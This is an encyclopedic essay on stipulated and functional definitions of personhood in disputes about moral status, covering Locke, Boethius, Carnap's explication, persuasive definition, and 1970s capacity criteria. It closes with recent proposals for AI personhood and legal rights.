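# Stipulated and functional definitions of personhood in disputes about moral status

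## Persons, moral status and the disputes about them

In everyday English a person is a human being. Philosophers and lawyers also use the word for a being that can think and plan, a being that nobody may kill for convenience, or a party that can sign a lease. Personhood is the condition of being a person in any of these senses. People have argued about it for about fifteen centuries, first in theology and later in philosophy, medicine and law. Most of the argument today is about doubtful cases, such as whether a human embryo is a person, whether a patient who will never regain consciousness still is, and whether a chimpanzee or a computer could be. People argue about these cases because they expect the answers to determine what anyone may do to such beings.

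### Three uses of one word

In the descriptive use, a person is a being with certain mental powers, usually reason and awareness of itself over time. Whether something is a person in this sense is a question about its psychology. In the moral use, a person is a being with full moral status, the strongest claim on other people's conduct that any being can have. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a survey of the field in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists "moral person" as a common label for such a being. In the legal use, a person is an entity that the law treats as a holder of rights or duties, whatever its nature.

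An ordinary adult is a person in every one of these senses, so nobody needs to distinguish them in daily life. Newborns are a harder case. DeGrazia and Millum, in *Moral Status*, count as persons only beings with a narrative identity (roughly, an understanding of oneself as living out a life story). They accept that newborns have none, but think that newborns surely have moral status. Most people go further and give newborns the same full moral status as adults. US federal law defines "person" to include every infant born alive. So a newborn is a legal person and, for most people, a moral one, but fails the usual descriptive tests.

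A corporation is a legal person because it can own land, make contracts and go to court under its own name. Its directors think and its shareholders can suffer, but it has no experiences of its own. Someone who ruins a company by fraud wrongs its owners and employees, but it would be odd to count the company itself among those hurt.

Arguments go wrong when someone shifts from one use of "person" to another. Suppose a philosopher shows that a foetus has no self-awareness. She has shown that it is not a person in the descriptive sense, but she needs a further moral premise to conclude that killing it wrongs nobody. The shift can also make people quarrel when they disagree about little. DeGrazia and Millum and the legal scholar Gary Francione all think that cruelty to a bird wrongs the bird. DeGrazia and Millum say that birds are not persons, while Francione, who wrote *Animals as Persons*,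 would include them because he uses the word for anything with full moral status.

### What moral status is

Someone who smashes a stranger's car wrongs the owner and does no wrong to the car. Someone who beats up the stranger wrongs the stranger. DeGrazia and Millum build their analysis on this difference. On their account, X has moral status if and only if

1. moral agents (those who can act on moral reasons) have obligations about how they treat X, and
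2. they have these obligations for X's sake.

People have obligations about other people's cars, but only for the owners' sake, so cars have no moral status. Nearly everyone agrees that kicking a dog is wrong, and the dispute is entirely about whether it is wrong for the dog's own sake. If it is wrong only because it distresses the owner or makes the kicker more callous, then dogs have no moral status either.

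DeGrazia and Millum then add a condition: we can act for a being's sake only if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. This is a substantive addition, because a believer who thinks a shrine deserves respect in its own right can accept both clauses and reject the condition. DeGrazia and Millum are sceptical of such claims, partly because cultures differ so much in what they hold sacred, and they would explain the respect by what the shrine means to the believer.

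DeGrazia and Millum write that moral status "is not a real property that individuals possess". In their analysis, to talk about moral status is to talk about obligations and the interests on which they rest. The term could therefore be dropped, but they keep it because it is shorter and because it captures the idea that a being matters in itself, apart from its use to others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey describes full moral status as a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even for the sake of some other good. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help it and to treat it fairly. These reasons apply to every moral agent. A father has an extra reason not to kill his daughter, but that reason is not part of her moral status because a stranger does not share it.

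The survey also distinguishes having a moral status from being treated as if one had it. Legislators might believe that some human beings lack full moral status but protect all human beings equally, because they fear that officials would misapply any finer distinction and harm people who do have that status. This may be an excellent reason for the policy, but the policy is then for the sake of the people who might be misclassified, so it does not show that the others have full moral status.

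### Sentience and its rivals

Sentience is the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience, so a creature that can feel only pain is sentient. DeGrazia and Millum hold that all sentient beings have moral status and that nothing else does, with some allowance for beings that will become sentient or once were. They argue that nothing can go better or worse for a being from its own point of view if it has no experiences that feel good or bad; a plant needs water only in the way that a car needs fuel. They also see no good reason to disregard any being's suffering. Their example is a wild bird that someone secretly beats to death. Nobody owns the bird and nobody will ever find out, yet the act is wrong, and they can find no adequate explanation except that it wrongs the bird.

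Counting similar interests equally leads to difficult comparisons. It implies that a cat's pain matters as much as the same amount of pain in a child. DeGrazia and Millum accept this, but they deny that killing a cat is therefore as bad as killing an adult human, because the adult loses more: projects, relationships and a future she already feels attached to. This explains why killing a typical adult is worse, but it applies much less well to an infant who will die of a disease before she can form any projects, or to someone whose severe cognitive impairment leaves her with roughly the interests of a dog. Most people think both have a far stronger moral claim than the dog. DeGrazia and Millum extend rights to some such human beings, but on separate grounds.

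Other philosophers base moral status on reason. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant grounded human dignity in autonomy, the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning. This gives adults a higher standing than dogs but excludes infants. Counting the potential to develop reason would include infants, but it would also include early foetuses. Critics such as Joel Feinberg have replied that potential is not enough, since a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the army.

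Basing moral status on species membership is attractive mainly because it includes every newborn and every impaired adult. But it is hard to say why ancestry or DNA should matter when the individual lacks the capacities that made the species seem special. Jeff McMahan imagines "Superchimps", chimpanzees with enhanced minds. If they came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would change, and on this view ordinary chimpanzees would rise in moral status without having changed. Other philosophers appeal to relationships, such as being someone's child. But a visiting Martian has no relationship with a human baby, and presumably it would still be wrong for him to kill it.

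The Stanford survey, from which these objections come, finds that no existing theory fully accounts for most people's belief that all conscious human beings have full moral status and most animals do not. Some philosophers respond by giving up part of the belief. Others look for a second basis for full status, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* lists proposals on which some human beings hold it by "courtesy" or by "proxy". *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that sentience and cognitive capacities come in degrees, so even philosophers who agreed on one of them would still have to justify how much of it a being needs.

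### Boethius and Locke

Two old definitions underlie much of this. One comes from the Roman philosopher Boethius, who was trying in the early sixth century to explain how Christ could be one person with two natures. In *A Treatise Against Eutyches and Nestorius*, he called the definition of person a matter of "very great perplexity" and settled on "the individual substance of a rational nature". A substance here is an individual thing that exists in its own right, such as a horse, but not a property such as the horse's colour. *The Definition of Person* (1985) recounts that Boethius did not count trees, lifeless bodies or anything without mind and reason as persons.

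Modern defenders of the substance view hold that a being is a person because of the kind of thing it is. A newborn cannot reason, but they consider her a person already because she has a rational nature. Many of them say the same of an embryo.

The psychological view, which bases personhood on what a being can do with its mind, comes from the English philosopher John Locke. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I*, he defines a person as an intelligent being that can reason and reflect, and "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing" at different times and places. He distinguishes the person from the "man", the living human animal. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the prince's memories with it, he argues, the result would be the same person as the prince, though nobody would call him the same man.

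Locke also called "person" a forensic term, one that people use to assign actions and their merit, and so to decide on reward and punishment. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, starts from this idea, taking persons to be beings that others can hold responsible and that have reason to care about their own future. He then argues that only beings with certain mental powers beyond bare experience can fill this role. He needs this argument because someone could accept the forensic role but dispute which powers it requires.

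### The metaphysical questions

Three metaphysical questions keep these disputes unresolved: which beings are conscious, whether we are essentially persons or essentially animals, and whether there is any fact about personhood.

There is plenty of evidence about consciousness. Researchers reason by analogy from human beings, using behaviour, the nervous system and the purpose a feeling might have served in evolution. Fish with a noxious chemical on their lips behave as if in pain, and do so less after a dose of morphine. Locusts, by contrast, keep feeding while a predator eats them. DeGrazia and Millum judge the evidence overwhelming for mammals and birds, fairly strong for bony fish and octopuses, and mixed for crustaceans and insects. They doubt that human foetuses are sentient before the third trimester. Bjorn Merker has argued that a basic form of consciousness may not need a cortex,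 which casts some doubt on most people's assumption that infants born without cerebral hemispheres are permanently unconscious.

More research will probably narrow the range. But an argument from analogy is weaker the less a creature resembles a human being, so it helps least with the creatures people are unsure about. Researchers also record only behaviour and tissue, so someone can accept all their measurements and still doubt that a crab feels anything.

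The question of what we essentially are is harder to settle by experiment. Olson and Witt (2020), in *Against Person Essentialism*, examine the common view that whatever is a person can exist only as a person. Combined with Locke's definition, this view implies that none of us was ever an embryo. It also implies that a woman who develops severe dementia stops existing, and that the confused resident of the nursing home is somebody else. Olson and Witt object that the resident has inherited some of the woman's memories and tastes through the same working brain, which makes her the same individual on almost any psychological account of survival. They compare being a person to being a lumberjack, which someone can become and later stop being. That fits animalism, the view that each of us is fundamentally a human organism.

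Two people can agree on the results of every scan and memory test and still disagree about who the patient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* lists brains, souls and bundles of mental states among the candidates for what we are, along with the view that we do not exist, and reports no consensus or dominant view.

Practical arguments depend on what we essentially are. The philosopher Don Marquis holds that killing a foetus is wrong because it takes away "a future like ours". The foetus had that future to lose if each of us is an organism, but if each of us is essentially a Lockean person, the future belonged to someone who did not yet exist. DeGrazia and Millum argue that a man in irreversible coma who had firmly refused life support still has an interest in having that wish honoured. They can argue this because they hold that we are essentially living beings,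 which means the man still exists and can have interests.

There may be no further fact about whether a being is a person once we know what it feels, remembers and can do. Locke blamed much of the difficulty about identity on "names ill-used" rather than on any obscurity in things, and a sceptic can likewise argue that whether a being is a person is a question about how to use a word. Defenders of the substance view disagree because they hold that a being either has a rational nature or lacks one, whatever anybody calls it. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against either view.

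People have to act before philosophers agree about moral status. Couples who have finished fertility treatment must decide what to do with their unused frozen embryos, and doctors must continue or withdraw life support from patients who will not wake. The past American practice of letting infants with Down syndrome die rested partly on a view of those infants' moral status. Delaying a decision also has effects, since the embryos stay frozen, the patient stays on the ventilator, and a mouse experiment under ethical review cannot proceed until the committee rules.

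## What a stipulated definition is and the argument for using one

A committee in this position can decide what "person" will mean in its own rules and leave the philosophical questions for later. Critics are likely to reply that the committee is wrong about what a person is. Whether that reply is fair depends on what sort of definition the committee gave, since "definition" can mean several different things.

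### Reporting a meaning and laying one down

Some definitions report how people use a word. A dictionary that defined "person" as "adult human being" would be wrong, because English speakers call children persons too. Other definitions are meant to describe what a thing is. A chemist bases a definition of gold on study of the metal, and Boethius seems to have attempted something similar for persons.

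A stipulated definition makes neither claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of an invented word, "raimex", stipulated to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Given this stipulation, everyone can be certain that raimexes are rational without examining one, but it doesn't establish whether any raimexes exist or whether a chimpanzee is one. A stipulation cannot be false, but it can be useless, or confusing if the word already has a meaning.

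Lawmakers often write definitions that seem to fall between reporting a word's usage and stipulating its meaning. "Adult" is a vague word, and a statute that defines an adult as anyone aged eighteen or over makes it precise. A forty-year-old was already clearly an adult and a baby clearly was not, and the statute changes neither. It settles only the doubtful cases, and the legislators could as easily have picked seventeen or nineteen. This is usually called a precising definition. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues that no definition can really be a compromise between reporting and stipulating. The statute is probably simplest to understand as a stipulation that was kept close to ordinary usage.

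Macklin (1983), in *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature*, argued that all the definitions of "person" in bioethics were prescriptive, even when their authors did not say so. She reasoned that a definition can report usage only if speakers share at least a core meaning, and these writers put the start of personhood anywhere from conception to well after birth. Her conclusion does not quite follow, because people can also disagree for a long time about a matter of fact. The philosopher Baruch Brody held that we discover rather than decide who is a person, because he feared that a prejudiced majority could otherwise define a minority as not human. Macklin asked what kind of discovery this would be. She found no bioethicist who thought science alone could make it, and she argued that religious answers would not persuade non-believers and that philosophers had been trying without success. These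 are good reasons to doubt that anyone will discover who is a person, but there could still be a fact to discover.

She did not much like the alternative either. If personhood were a political decision, it would depend on whether opponents or supporters of abortion had more power at the time. This worry is smaller for a committee that claims only to have fixed a word's meaning for its own rules, but it remains because the stronger side still gets to write the rules.

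### Explication

The twentieth-century philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of deliberately replacing a vague concept, a process he called explication. Ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish. This was not a mistake, since the everyday concept worked well enough for selling fish. But biologists needed a category about which they could state general truths, so they replaced the everyday one with something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales.

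Explication has two steps. The first is to say which use of the old word needs replacing. Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact account of truth for sentences and left "true friend" alone. Someone explicating "person" would have to say whether the word is wanted for deciding whom doctors must keep alive or for deciding who can own land. The second step is to give explicit rules for the new concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, lists his four criteria for a good replacement, each of them a matter of degree:

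- similarity: the new concept can do the old one's work in the contexts that matter, though considerable differences are acceptable;
- exactness: its rules are clearer than the old ones;
- fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws or connects with theories that already work;
- simplicity: it is the simplest concept that does well on the other three.

"Human being over the age of two" is an exact and simple replacement for "person", but most people would reject it as too different from what they mean by the word, because it leaves out babies. "Being with a rational nature" is closer to what many people mean but much less exact.

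A vague word may need more than one replacement. Carnap found two concepts in the scientific claim that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. In one sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis's probability given that evidence is above some high threshold. In the other, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. A positive test that raises a patient's chance of having a disease from 1% to 10% confirms the disease in the second sense, but 10% is far too low to confirm it in the first. Carnap showed that earlier philosophers had derived the absurd result that every statement confirms every other by mixing premises about one concept with premises about the other.

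"Person" may likewise have one working sense for consent to research and another for withdrawing life support. Macklin, however, thought a general conception more valuable than one made for a single purpose. She pointed out that a definition that starts personhood at foetal viability doesn't help with a patient in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease. This is a serious defect in a theory of persons, but a much smaller one in the rules of a committee that only considers cases involving foetuses.

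On Carnap's approach, no replacement is the correct one, and people can ask only which serves a given purpose better. Peter Strawson objected that this changes the subject instead of solving the original philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and disappear when stated precisely. His reply may not satisfy, for example, a couple who want to know whether their frozen embryo is a person. They may understand the clinic's definition and still want an answer to their own question.

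Brun uses "explication" only for replacing a term to serve a theory, not for making a word more exact for purely practical reasons. Most working senses of "person" therefore resemble explications but don't strictly qualify. Because a hospital doesn't use its definition to find laws of nature, the definition's fruitfulness has to mean something more modest, such as whether different doctors using it reach the same decision about the same patient.

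### Two meanings of "functional"

Writers on personhood use "functional" for two different ideas. One is a capacity definition, in which the functions belong to the being, which is a person because of what it can do. Ware (2009), who defends the view that human persons have an essence, uses the word in this sense when he calls his opponents' model "functionalist". His leading example is Joseph Fletcher, whose indicators of humanhood include minimum intelligence, self-awareness and a sense of time.

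The other idea is that a definition can be judged by whether it serves the concept's purpose. Mathematicians mainly need two ordered pairs ⟨x, y⟩ to be equal exactly when their first members match and their second members match. Defining the pair as the set {{x}, {x, y}} achieves this, so they accept its odd side effects, such as making x a member of a member of the pair. A status definition of personhood is judged in the same way. Communities give certain rights and duties to things such as corporations because the arrangement is useful, so whether a corporation can think is irrelevant.

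The two ideas need different evidence. If Fletcher's indicators are the test, a critic can show that a being is not a person by showing that it lacks them, but if personhood is a status, the critic has to show that granting it does not achieve its purpose. Legislators can also combine the two ideas by choosing a capacity as their test because it is easy to check and is found in roughly the beings they want to protect.

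### What a definition cannot prove

Logicians traditionally require two things of a stipulated definition. L is the language before the definition, and L+ is L with the new word and its definition added.

- Eliminability: for every sentence of L+ there is a sentence of L that is provably equivalent to it in L+. In other words, speakers can always replace the new word.
- Conservativeness: if a sentence of L is provable in L+, it was already provable in L. In other words, the definition proves nothing new that people can state without the new word.

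According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mere stipulation should not let us establish "new things about, for example, the moon". Some attempted definitions fail this requirement. Suppose someone says that a number x is G if x is greater than y and less than 10, but never says what y is. If y is 4, then 5 is G, and if y is 6, then 5 is not G. The definition leads to a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including claims about the moon. A rule that called an animal a person if it had a better memory than some other animal, without saying which, would fail in the same way, because a dog might be a person compared with a goldfish but not compared with its owner.

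Now suppose a committee defines a *person-R* as anything that keeps a trace of past events and uses it in what it does later. The R is for retention. A chatbot saves notes on earlier conversations and draws on them in its replies. Someone might then argue as follows:

1. The chatbot keeps a trace of past events and uses it later.
2. Anything that does this is a person-R.
3. So the chatbot is a person-R.
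4. Nobody may delete a person-R.
5. So nobody may delete the chatbot.

The first step is an observation and the second is the definition. The third follows, but it only repeats the first using the new word. Step 5 does not contain the new word, so by conservativeness the definition cannot have made it provable. If we replace "person-R" with "thing that keeps and uses a trace of past events" throughout any proof that uses the definition, every valid step remains valid, and the definition becomes the triviality that anything that keeps and uses a trace keeps and uses a trace. So if step 5 could be proved from the observation and the definition, it could be proved from the observation alone. It cannot be, because nothing about deletion follows from the fact that a program saves notes.

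The argument depends on step 4, which is a bridge principle, a separate moral or legal claim that whatever meets the definition should be treated in a certain way. People can agree on the definition and still disagree about this principle. Because the definition is eliminable, we can examine the principle by replacing the new word with its definition. Step 4 then reads "nobody may delete anything that keeps and uses a trace of past events". This protects the chatbot, but also a spam filter and a phone keyboard that has learned its owner's spelling. The committee might accept the principle anyway, or it might prefer a weaker one, for instance that a company must warn users before deleting a person-R.

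The guarantee holds only if the defined word is new, because the formal account assumes that L does not already contain it. The law already has many rules about "persons". If a statute forbids killing a person, and legislators then declare that "person" in that statute means person-R, they do more than stipulate. The statute is already a bridge principle, and the new definition extends it to many new things. The "-R" is clumsy, but it avoids this problem by making the defined word new.

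A writer can also define "person" in purely moral terms. Michael Tooley uses the word to mean a being with a serious right to life, so persons have that right by definition. His substantive claim is that only a being with a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences is a person. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum instead define persons by narrative identity, because they find this definition most useful for ethics. They then argue separately that persons have rights because they have certain longer-term interests. DeGrazia has written that they "stipulate a conception of personhood". Either approach is honest as long as the writer argues for the moral claim somewhere.

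### Persuasive definition

A writer can skip that argument without anyone noticing. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson coined the term "persuasive definition" for a definition that gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. ICAR's *Persuasive Definition*, an entry from a French research laboratory, retells his example. One man says that a mutual friend lacks culture because he has little education and few literary references. The other replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and therefore has far deeper culture than many educated people. The second man has changed what "culture" describes but still uses the word as praise.

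The chatbot argument equivocates once the suffix is dropped. In "The chatbot remembers, so it is a person, and nobody may destroy a person," the first "person" means person-R and the second has its ordinary moral weight. The sentence sounds like a short argument from an observation, and the bridge principle is hidden, so it seems to need no defense. Conservativeness does not prevent this, because it limits what people can prove and does not affect what they feel when they hear a word.

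Macklin took a real example from the abortion debate. Mary Anne Warren listed five traits, including consciousness and reasoning. She said that anyone who thought a being with none of these traits was a person had "no notion at all of what a person is". But she had also said that "person" is partly a moral concept, and that calling something a person admits it to the moral community. John Noonan, who defended the traditional Catholic view, understood the word well enough. He was proposing to admit the foetus to that community, and Warren's list of traits could not by itself show that he was wrong.

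People who defend the ordinary meaning of a word may also be using a definition to persuade. ICAR's entry points out that the first speaker in Stevenson's story also relies on a definition of culture that excludes the friend, and Stevenson charges only the second speaker with persuasion. Someone who says that a chimpanzee cannot have rights because "person" simply means "human being" is using a familiar definition to settle a moral question, and needs to give an argument too.

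Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, thinks some persuasive definitions are legitimate. Gandhi reportedly defined victory as an outcome after which the defeated do not hate the victor, and few people would call that a trick. Aberdein accepts a persuasive definition if the speaker makes clear which theory the new meaning comes from and justifies it. When a serious argument depends on the definition, he also wants a reason for attaching the new meaning to the disputed word instead of a new one. This seems right, and it is a demanding standard for "person", because the word is attractive largely for its moral weight.

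### The argument for a working definition

The case for fixing a working sense of "person" and leaving the metaphysics open has four premises:

1. Someone has to decide now.
2. Philosophers will not settle the metaphysics in time.
3. A shared criterion is enough for the decision.
4. People who disagree about the metaphysics can agree on criteria that anyone can observe.

So the people involved should agree on an observable criterion for this decision and act on it.

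The first premise is true only if waiting is worse than deciding and the decision depends on who counts as a person. Macklin lists writers who deny that decisions about abortion depend on personhood. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that abortion can be permissible even if the foetus is a person, because its rights do not override the mother's. Patricia King argued that lawmakers have reasons to protect the health of a foetus whether or not it is a person. If either is right, legislators may face an urgent decision about abortion or prenatal health that they can make without a definition of personhood.

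The second premise is that the metaphysical questions will not be answered before the decision has to be made, even if they can be answered eventually. Ten years is too long to wait for a decision about a patient on a ventilator, but perhaps not for one about a statute that legislators can amend. The decision must also depend on the unanswered question. A committee that needs to know only whether mice feel pain may get a good enough answer from biologists, even if philosophers still disagree about whether we are essentially animals.

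The third premise holds only if the parties accept a bridge principle and the criterion gives an answer in the cases they actually face. Kramer (2023), in *Prospects for Engineering Personhood*, describes how this might help hospital staff, who already have too much to think about. They could answer one question, "Is this a person?", where they might otherwise have to answer three or four. He adds that the content of the concept must be public and the rules for applying it clear, since people who don't know they are using a shortcut can easily go wrong. The premise also requires people to abide by the result when they think it is mistaken. A driver who thinks a speed limit is too low can still keep to it, but sharing a criterion may not be enough for someone who believes it allows doctors to kill innocent people.

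The fourth premise is ambiguous, because people can agree that a being meets a criterion without agreeing to use it. Noonan counts anyone conceived by human parents as a person, while Tooley requires a concept of oneself. Both would accept that a newly fertilised human egg has human parents and no concept of itself, but the argument needs them to agree on which criterion to use. Macklin thought that writers on personhood choose their criteria to fit moral views they already hold, and both men can see in advance which beings each criterion would protect. For the premise to be true, enough people on each side must be willing to adopt a criterion that sometimes conflicts with their moral views.

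## Persons defined by what they can do

Most proposed criteria for personhood are mental capacities, and most descend from Locke's definition of a person as a being that reasons and recognizes itself as the same being over time. The lists of criteria that writers still argue about date from the 1970s, when abortion and life support were urgent public questions in the United States. Some of the people who wrote these lists claimed to have discovered what persons are, while others chose what the word would mean.

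### Fletcher, Tooley, Warren and Dennett

The theologian Joseph Fletcher published *Indicators of Humanhood: A Tentative Profile of Man* in 1972. He wanted one list that would serve for abortion, euthanasia and ordinary surgery. The 1979 version, whose headings Macklin reproduces, has fifteen positive indicators: a sense of time, a sense of the past, a sense of the future, relating to other people, caring about them, communicating, self-awareness, self-control, control over one's existence, minimum intelligence, curiosity, the ability to change, a balance of reason and feeling, idiosyncrasy, and a working neocortex (the outer part of the brain, on which thought depends). Fletcher added five negative propositions. Human beings are not essentially parents, sexual beings or worshippers; they are not bundles of rights; and they are not opposed to the artificial.

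Fletcher wrote as if he were describing what human beings are. He said that people with the most severe intellectual disabilities, whom he called "idiots", "are not human" and have no mind at all. But he also set cutoffs for his first indicator, so that anyone who scored below 40 on a standard intelligence test was questionably a person, and anyone below 20 was not one. Testers calculate these scores by comparing people with an average, and 20 marks no natural boundary, so Fletcher must have chosen that figure. He did not say clearly how doctors may treat people who fall below it. He rejected talk of rights and judged acts by their consequences, so a reader who accepts his whole list still needs a principle linking personhood to treatment before drawing any practical conclusion.

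Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, has a single condition for being a person, which for him means having a serious right to life. The being must have the concept of a self that continues through time as the subject of experiences and other mental states, and must believe that it is such a self. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A has a right to X only if A is a subject of experiences and is capable of desiring X. If A does desire X, other people have an obligation, unless something outweighs it, not to take X away.
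2. The right to life is a right to continue existing as a subject of experiences.
3. Nothing can desire to continue existing as such a subject unless it has the concept of one and believes that it is one.
4. So nothing without that concept and that belief has a right to life.

Tooley supports the first step by pointing out that someone who destroys a thing at its owner's request does not violate the owner's right to it. He adds the requirement of experience to exclude a machine that "wants" to recharge its battery only in the sense that it searches for a socket. He admits that the analysis needs amending. One objection is that a newborn can inherit a house although she cannot want one. Tooley could reply that her right protects what she will want later, but she will later want to be alive too. Critics also point out that the belief requirement seems to exclude most Buddhists, who deny that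 there is a continuing self.

Tooley distinguishes the right to life from other rights. Most adults would rather be tortured for an hour than killed, so killing an adult seems worse than torturing one. He thinks torturing a newborn kitten is worse than killing it, and that the kitten may have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life. He also thinks that adult cats, dogs and polar bears may turn out to have a right to life.

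Michael Tooley chooses what "person" means, but his condition for being one is a moral claim that he defends by argument. He says that whether a given creature meets it is a purely factual question. In a later text with the same title, *Abortion and infanticide*, he calls his conclusion about infants tentative, because studies of the developing brain could change it.

Mary Anne Warren, writing in 1973, listed five traits:

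1. consciousness, and in particular the ability to feel pain;
2. reasoning, which she understood as a developed ability to solve new and fairly complex problems;
3. self-motivated activity, which neither genes nor outside forces directly control;
4. the ability to communicate messages of indefinitely many kinds on indefinitely many topics;
5. self-awareness and a concept of oneself.

Warren claimed to be reporting what "person" means, and she thought nearly everyone shares the concept, including both sides of the abortion debate. She did not settle how many of the traits a being needs. She thought the first two might be enough and the first three "quite probably" were, and that all three looked like good candidates for necessary conditions. This vagueness is harmless in an everyday word, but a hospital would have to decide how many traits are required. Her argument about abortion relied on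 the weaker claim that a being with none of the traits is not a person. That claim covers an early foetus, but she would need a further argument for a foetus in the third trimester, which may be able to feel pain.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett published six conditions in 1976. A person

1. is rational;
2. is something to which we ascribe mental states such as beliefs and desires;
3. is something towards which others take a certain attitude or "stance";
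4. can take that stance towards others in return;
5. can communicate in language;
6. is conscious in some special way, usually described as self-consciousness.

Dennett argued that these conditions build on one another. The first three go together, because treating something as having beliefs means expecting it to act rationally on them. People can treat a chess computer this way, so these three are not enough for personhood. The fourth condition requires a being that can see others as having beliefs. Dennett thought language depends on this ability, because a speaker who means something intends the listener to recognise that intention. He thought self-consciousness in turn depends on language.

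The third condition, unlike the others, concerns what other people do. Dennett took his conditions from familiar philosophical themes and argued that each is correct on some interpretation, so he was mainly clarifying an existing concept. But he found it hard to say whether all six together are sufficient for personhood. In his view, "person" is partly an ideal that actual human beings only approximate.

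### Narrative identity

DeGrazia and Millum are the most open about choosing their definition of a person. In *Moral Status*, they require a narrative identity, which is a fairly complex understanding of oneself. The life story can be implicit, so a person need never have told it to anyone. Such a being can make plans and carry them out, and can remember experiences from her own past (episodic memory). A woman who saves for a house because she remembers being evicted as a child is using both abilities. They think that persons include at least all cognitively normal human beings beyond the toddler years.

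DeGrazia and Millum do not claim that people who use the word "person" differently misunderstand it. They accept that lawyers and most other people call newborns persons, but this does not refute their claims, which are about persons as they have defined them.

This need not worry them, because on their account newborns, like other sentient beings, have moral status anyway. Persons also have rights that usually prevent others from sacrificing a person's interests for a greater total benefit.

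To justify this difference, DeGrazia and Millum imagine creatures that feel pleasure and pain but live from moment to moment, with no memories or expectations. It matters little to such creatures which of them has some future pleasure, so it makes sense to accept a small loss to one for a larger gain to another. They contrast these creatures with Abe, a former rower and new father who wants above all to raise a family. His country conscripts him to train for the Olympics far from home. Even if the public gains more than Abe loses, he has lost something he had built his life around. People with long-term projects need rights to protect them against such trade-offs.

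This argument works well for the right not to be conscripted but less well for the right not to be tortured, since an hour of torture might hurt a creature without plans as much as one with them.

Awareness of oneself over time also comes in degrees. A two-year-old may try hard at toilet training so that his mother will be pleased when she comes home. A dog may bury a bone because its owner has taken bones away before. Both have some awareness of themselves over time but no narrative identity, or life story. DeGrazia and Millum therefore give such beings weaker rights. Any right can be overridden if enough is at stake, and a weaker right can be overridden when less is at stake. Elephants appear to have more of this awareness than cats, so their rights would be stronger.

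DeGrazia and Millum apply the scheme to great apes, which they call "borderline persons". Chimpanzees use stems to probe for insects and deceive one another to achieve their goals, and great apes generally keep track of kin, alliances and past fights. DeGrazia and Millum do not think this is enough evidence of narrative identity, but they would still give great apes roughly the protection in research that young children have. That rules out any significant risk except in treatment that is the animal's best option. They also want researchers to respect an ape's refusal. At the National Zoo in Washington, orangutans can join or decline a cognitive study when a scientist invites them with a familiar hand gesture.

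If rights vary with self-awareness, an orangutan's rights would be nearly as strong even if it were not a person. "Person" is then only a name for the top of the scale, and exactly where the top begins matters much less. This makes the definition easier to accept, but less important in deciding what rights a being has.

### Two proposals for AI

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, draws on Locke, Dennett and others for three conditions that an AI system would have to meet:

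- agency: it is useful to describe the system as having beliefs and goals. Ward thinks this is essentially the same as saying that the system adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals;
- theory of mind: the system has beliefs about other agents' beliefs, or similar states, and can use this understanding to communicate in language;
- self-awareness: the system knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by introspection, and can evaluate its own aims and change them.

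Someone can know a fact about themselves without knowing that it applies to them. A shopper may notice that someone is leaving a trail of sugar on the floor before he realises that the torn bag is his. Similarly, an AI system might know that systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but not send any because it does not know that it is such a system.

Ward found the evidence about the language models of the time inconclusive. The models beat people on some tests of theory of mind, but their scores changed considerably with the wording of the prompt. They answered questions about themselves better than chance but worse than people did. Ward knew of no test for whether a system could reflect on its own goals.

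Ward describes the three conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and does not claim to have discovered what a person is. Philosophers have no agreed account, he observes, so he selects themes that many of them accept and that researchers can apply to AI. Agency depends on whether it is useful to describe a system as having mental states such as beliefs, so researchers can agree that a system has agency while disagreeing about whether it really believes anything. Consciousness is not one of the conditions, so a system could meet all three and feel nothing. DeGrazia and Millum would say that such a system has no moral status. Ward suggests that it may be unethical to seek control over AI systems if they are persons. That would follow from his conditions only with a further principle, such as that anything that meets them has moral status, which anyone who bases moral status on sentience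 would reject.

It is also unclear what the conditions should apply to. Ward asks whether each running copy of a model would be a separate person, and what would happen if someone trained one copy a little further. He doubts that these questions have definite answers.

*MVP: The Minimal Viable Person* (2025), a preprint, assumes that AI systems deserve civil rights and looks for the smallest legal change that would provide them. Laws in the G7 countries give many rights to "natural persons", meaning human beings. France and Germany define the term explicitly, Italy and Japan define it indirectly through birth and death, and Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States leave it implicit. The preprint proposes a new definition that would include "any entity capable of consciousness, selfhood, and rational agency". This is much more than a stipulation for a stated purpose, because its whole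 appeal is that it would extend hundreds of existing rules that use the term to qualifying AI systems at once.

An entity's rights would depend on how much consciousness, selfhood and agency it has, as measured by new regulatory bodies. More consciousness would bring more protection of its welfare, more selfhood would bring more legal standing and autonomy, and more agency would bring more liability.

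The proposal still requires consciousness, defined as the capacity for subjective experience, so regulators would have to settle the philosophical dispute about consciousness before they could admit any AI system as a person. *MVP* itself describes how much the outcome would depend on the theory they chose. If they adopted a functionalist theory, which defines consciousness by how a system is organised, corporations and insect colonies might qualify as natural persons, and destroying a wasps' nest would then be illegal. No computer would qualify if they adopted a theory that required living brain tissue.

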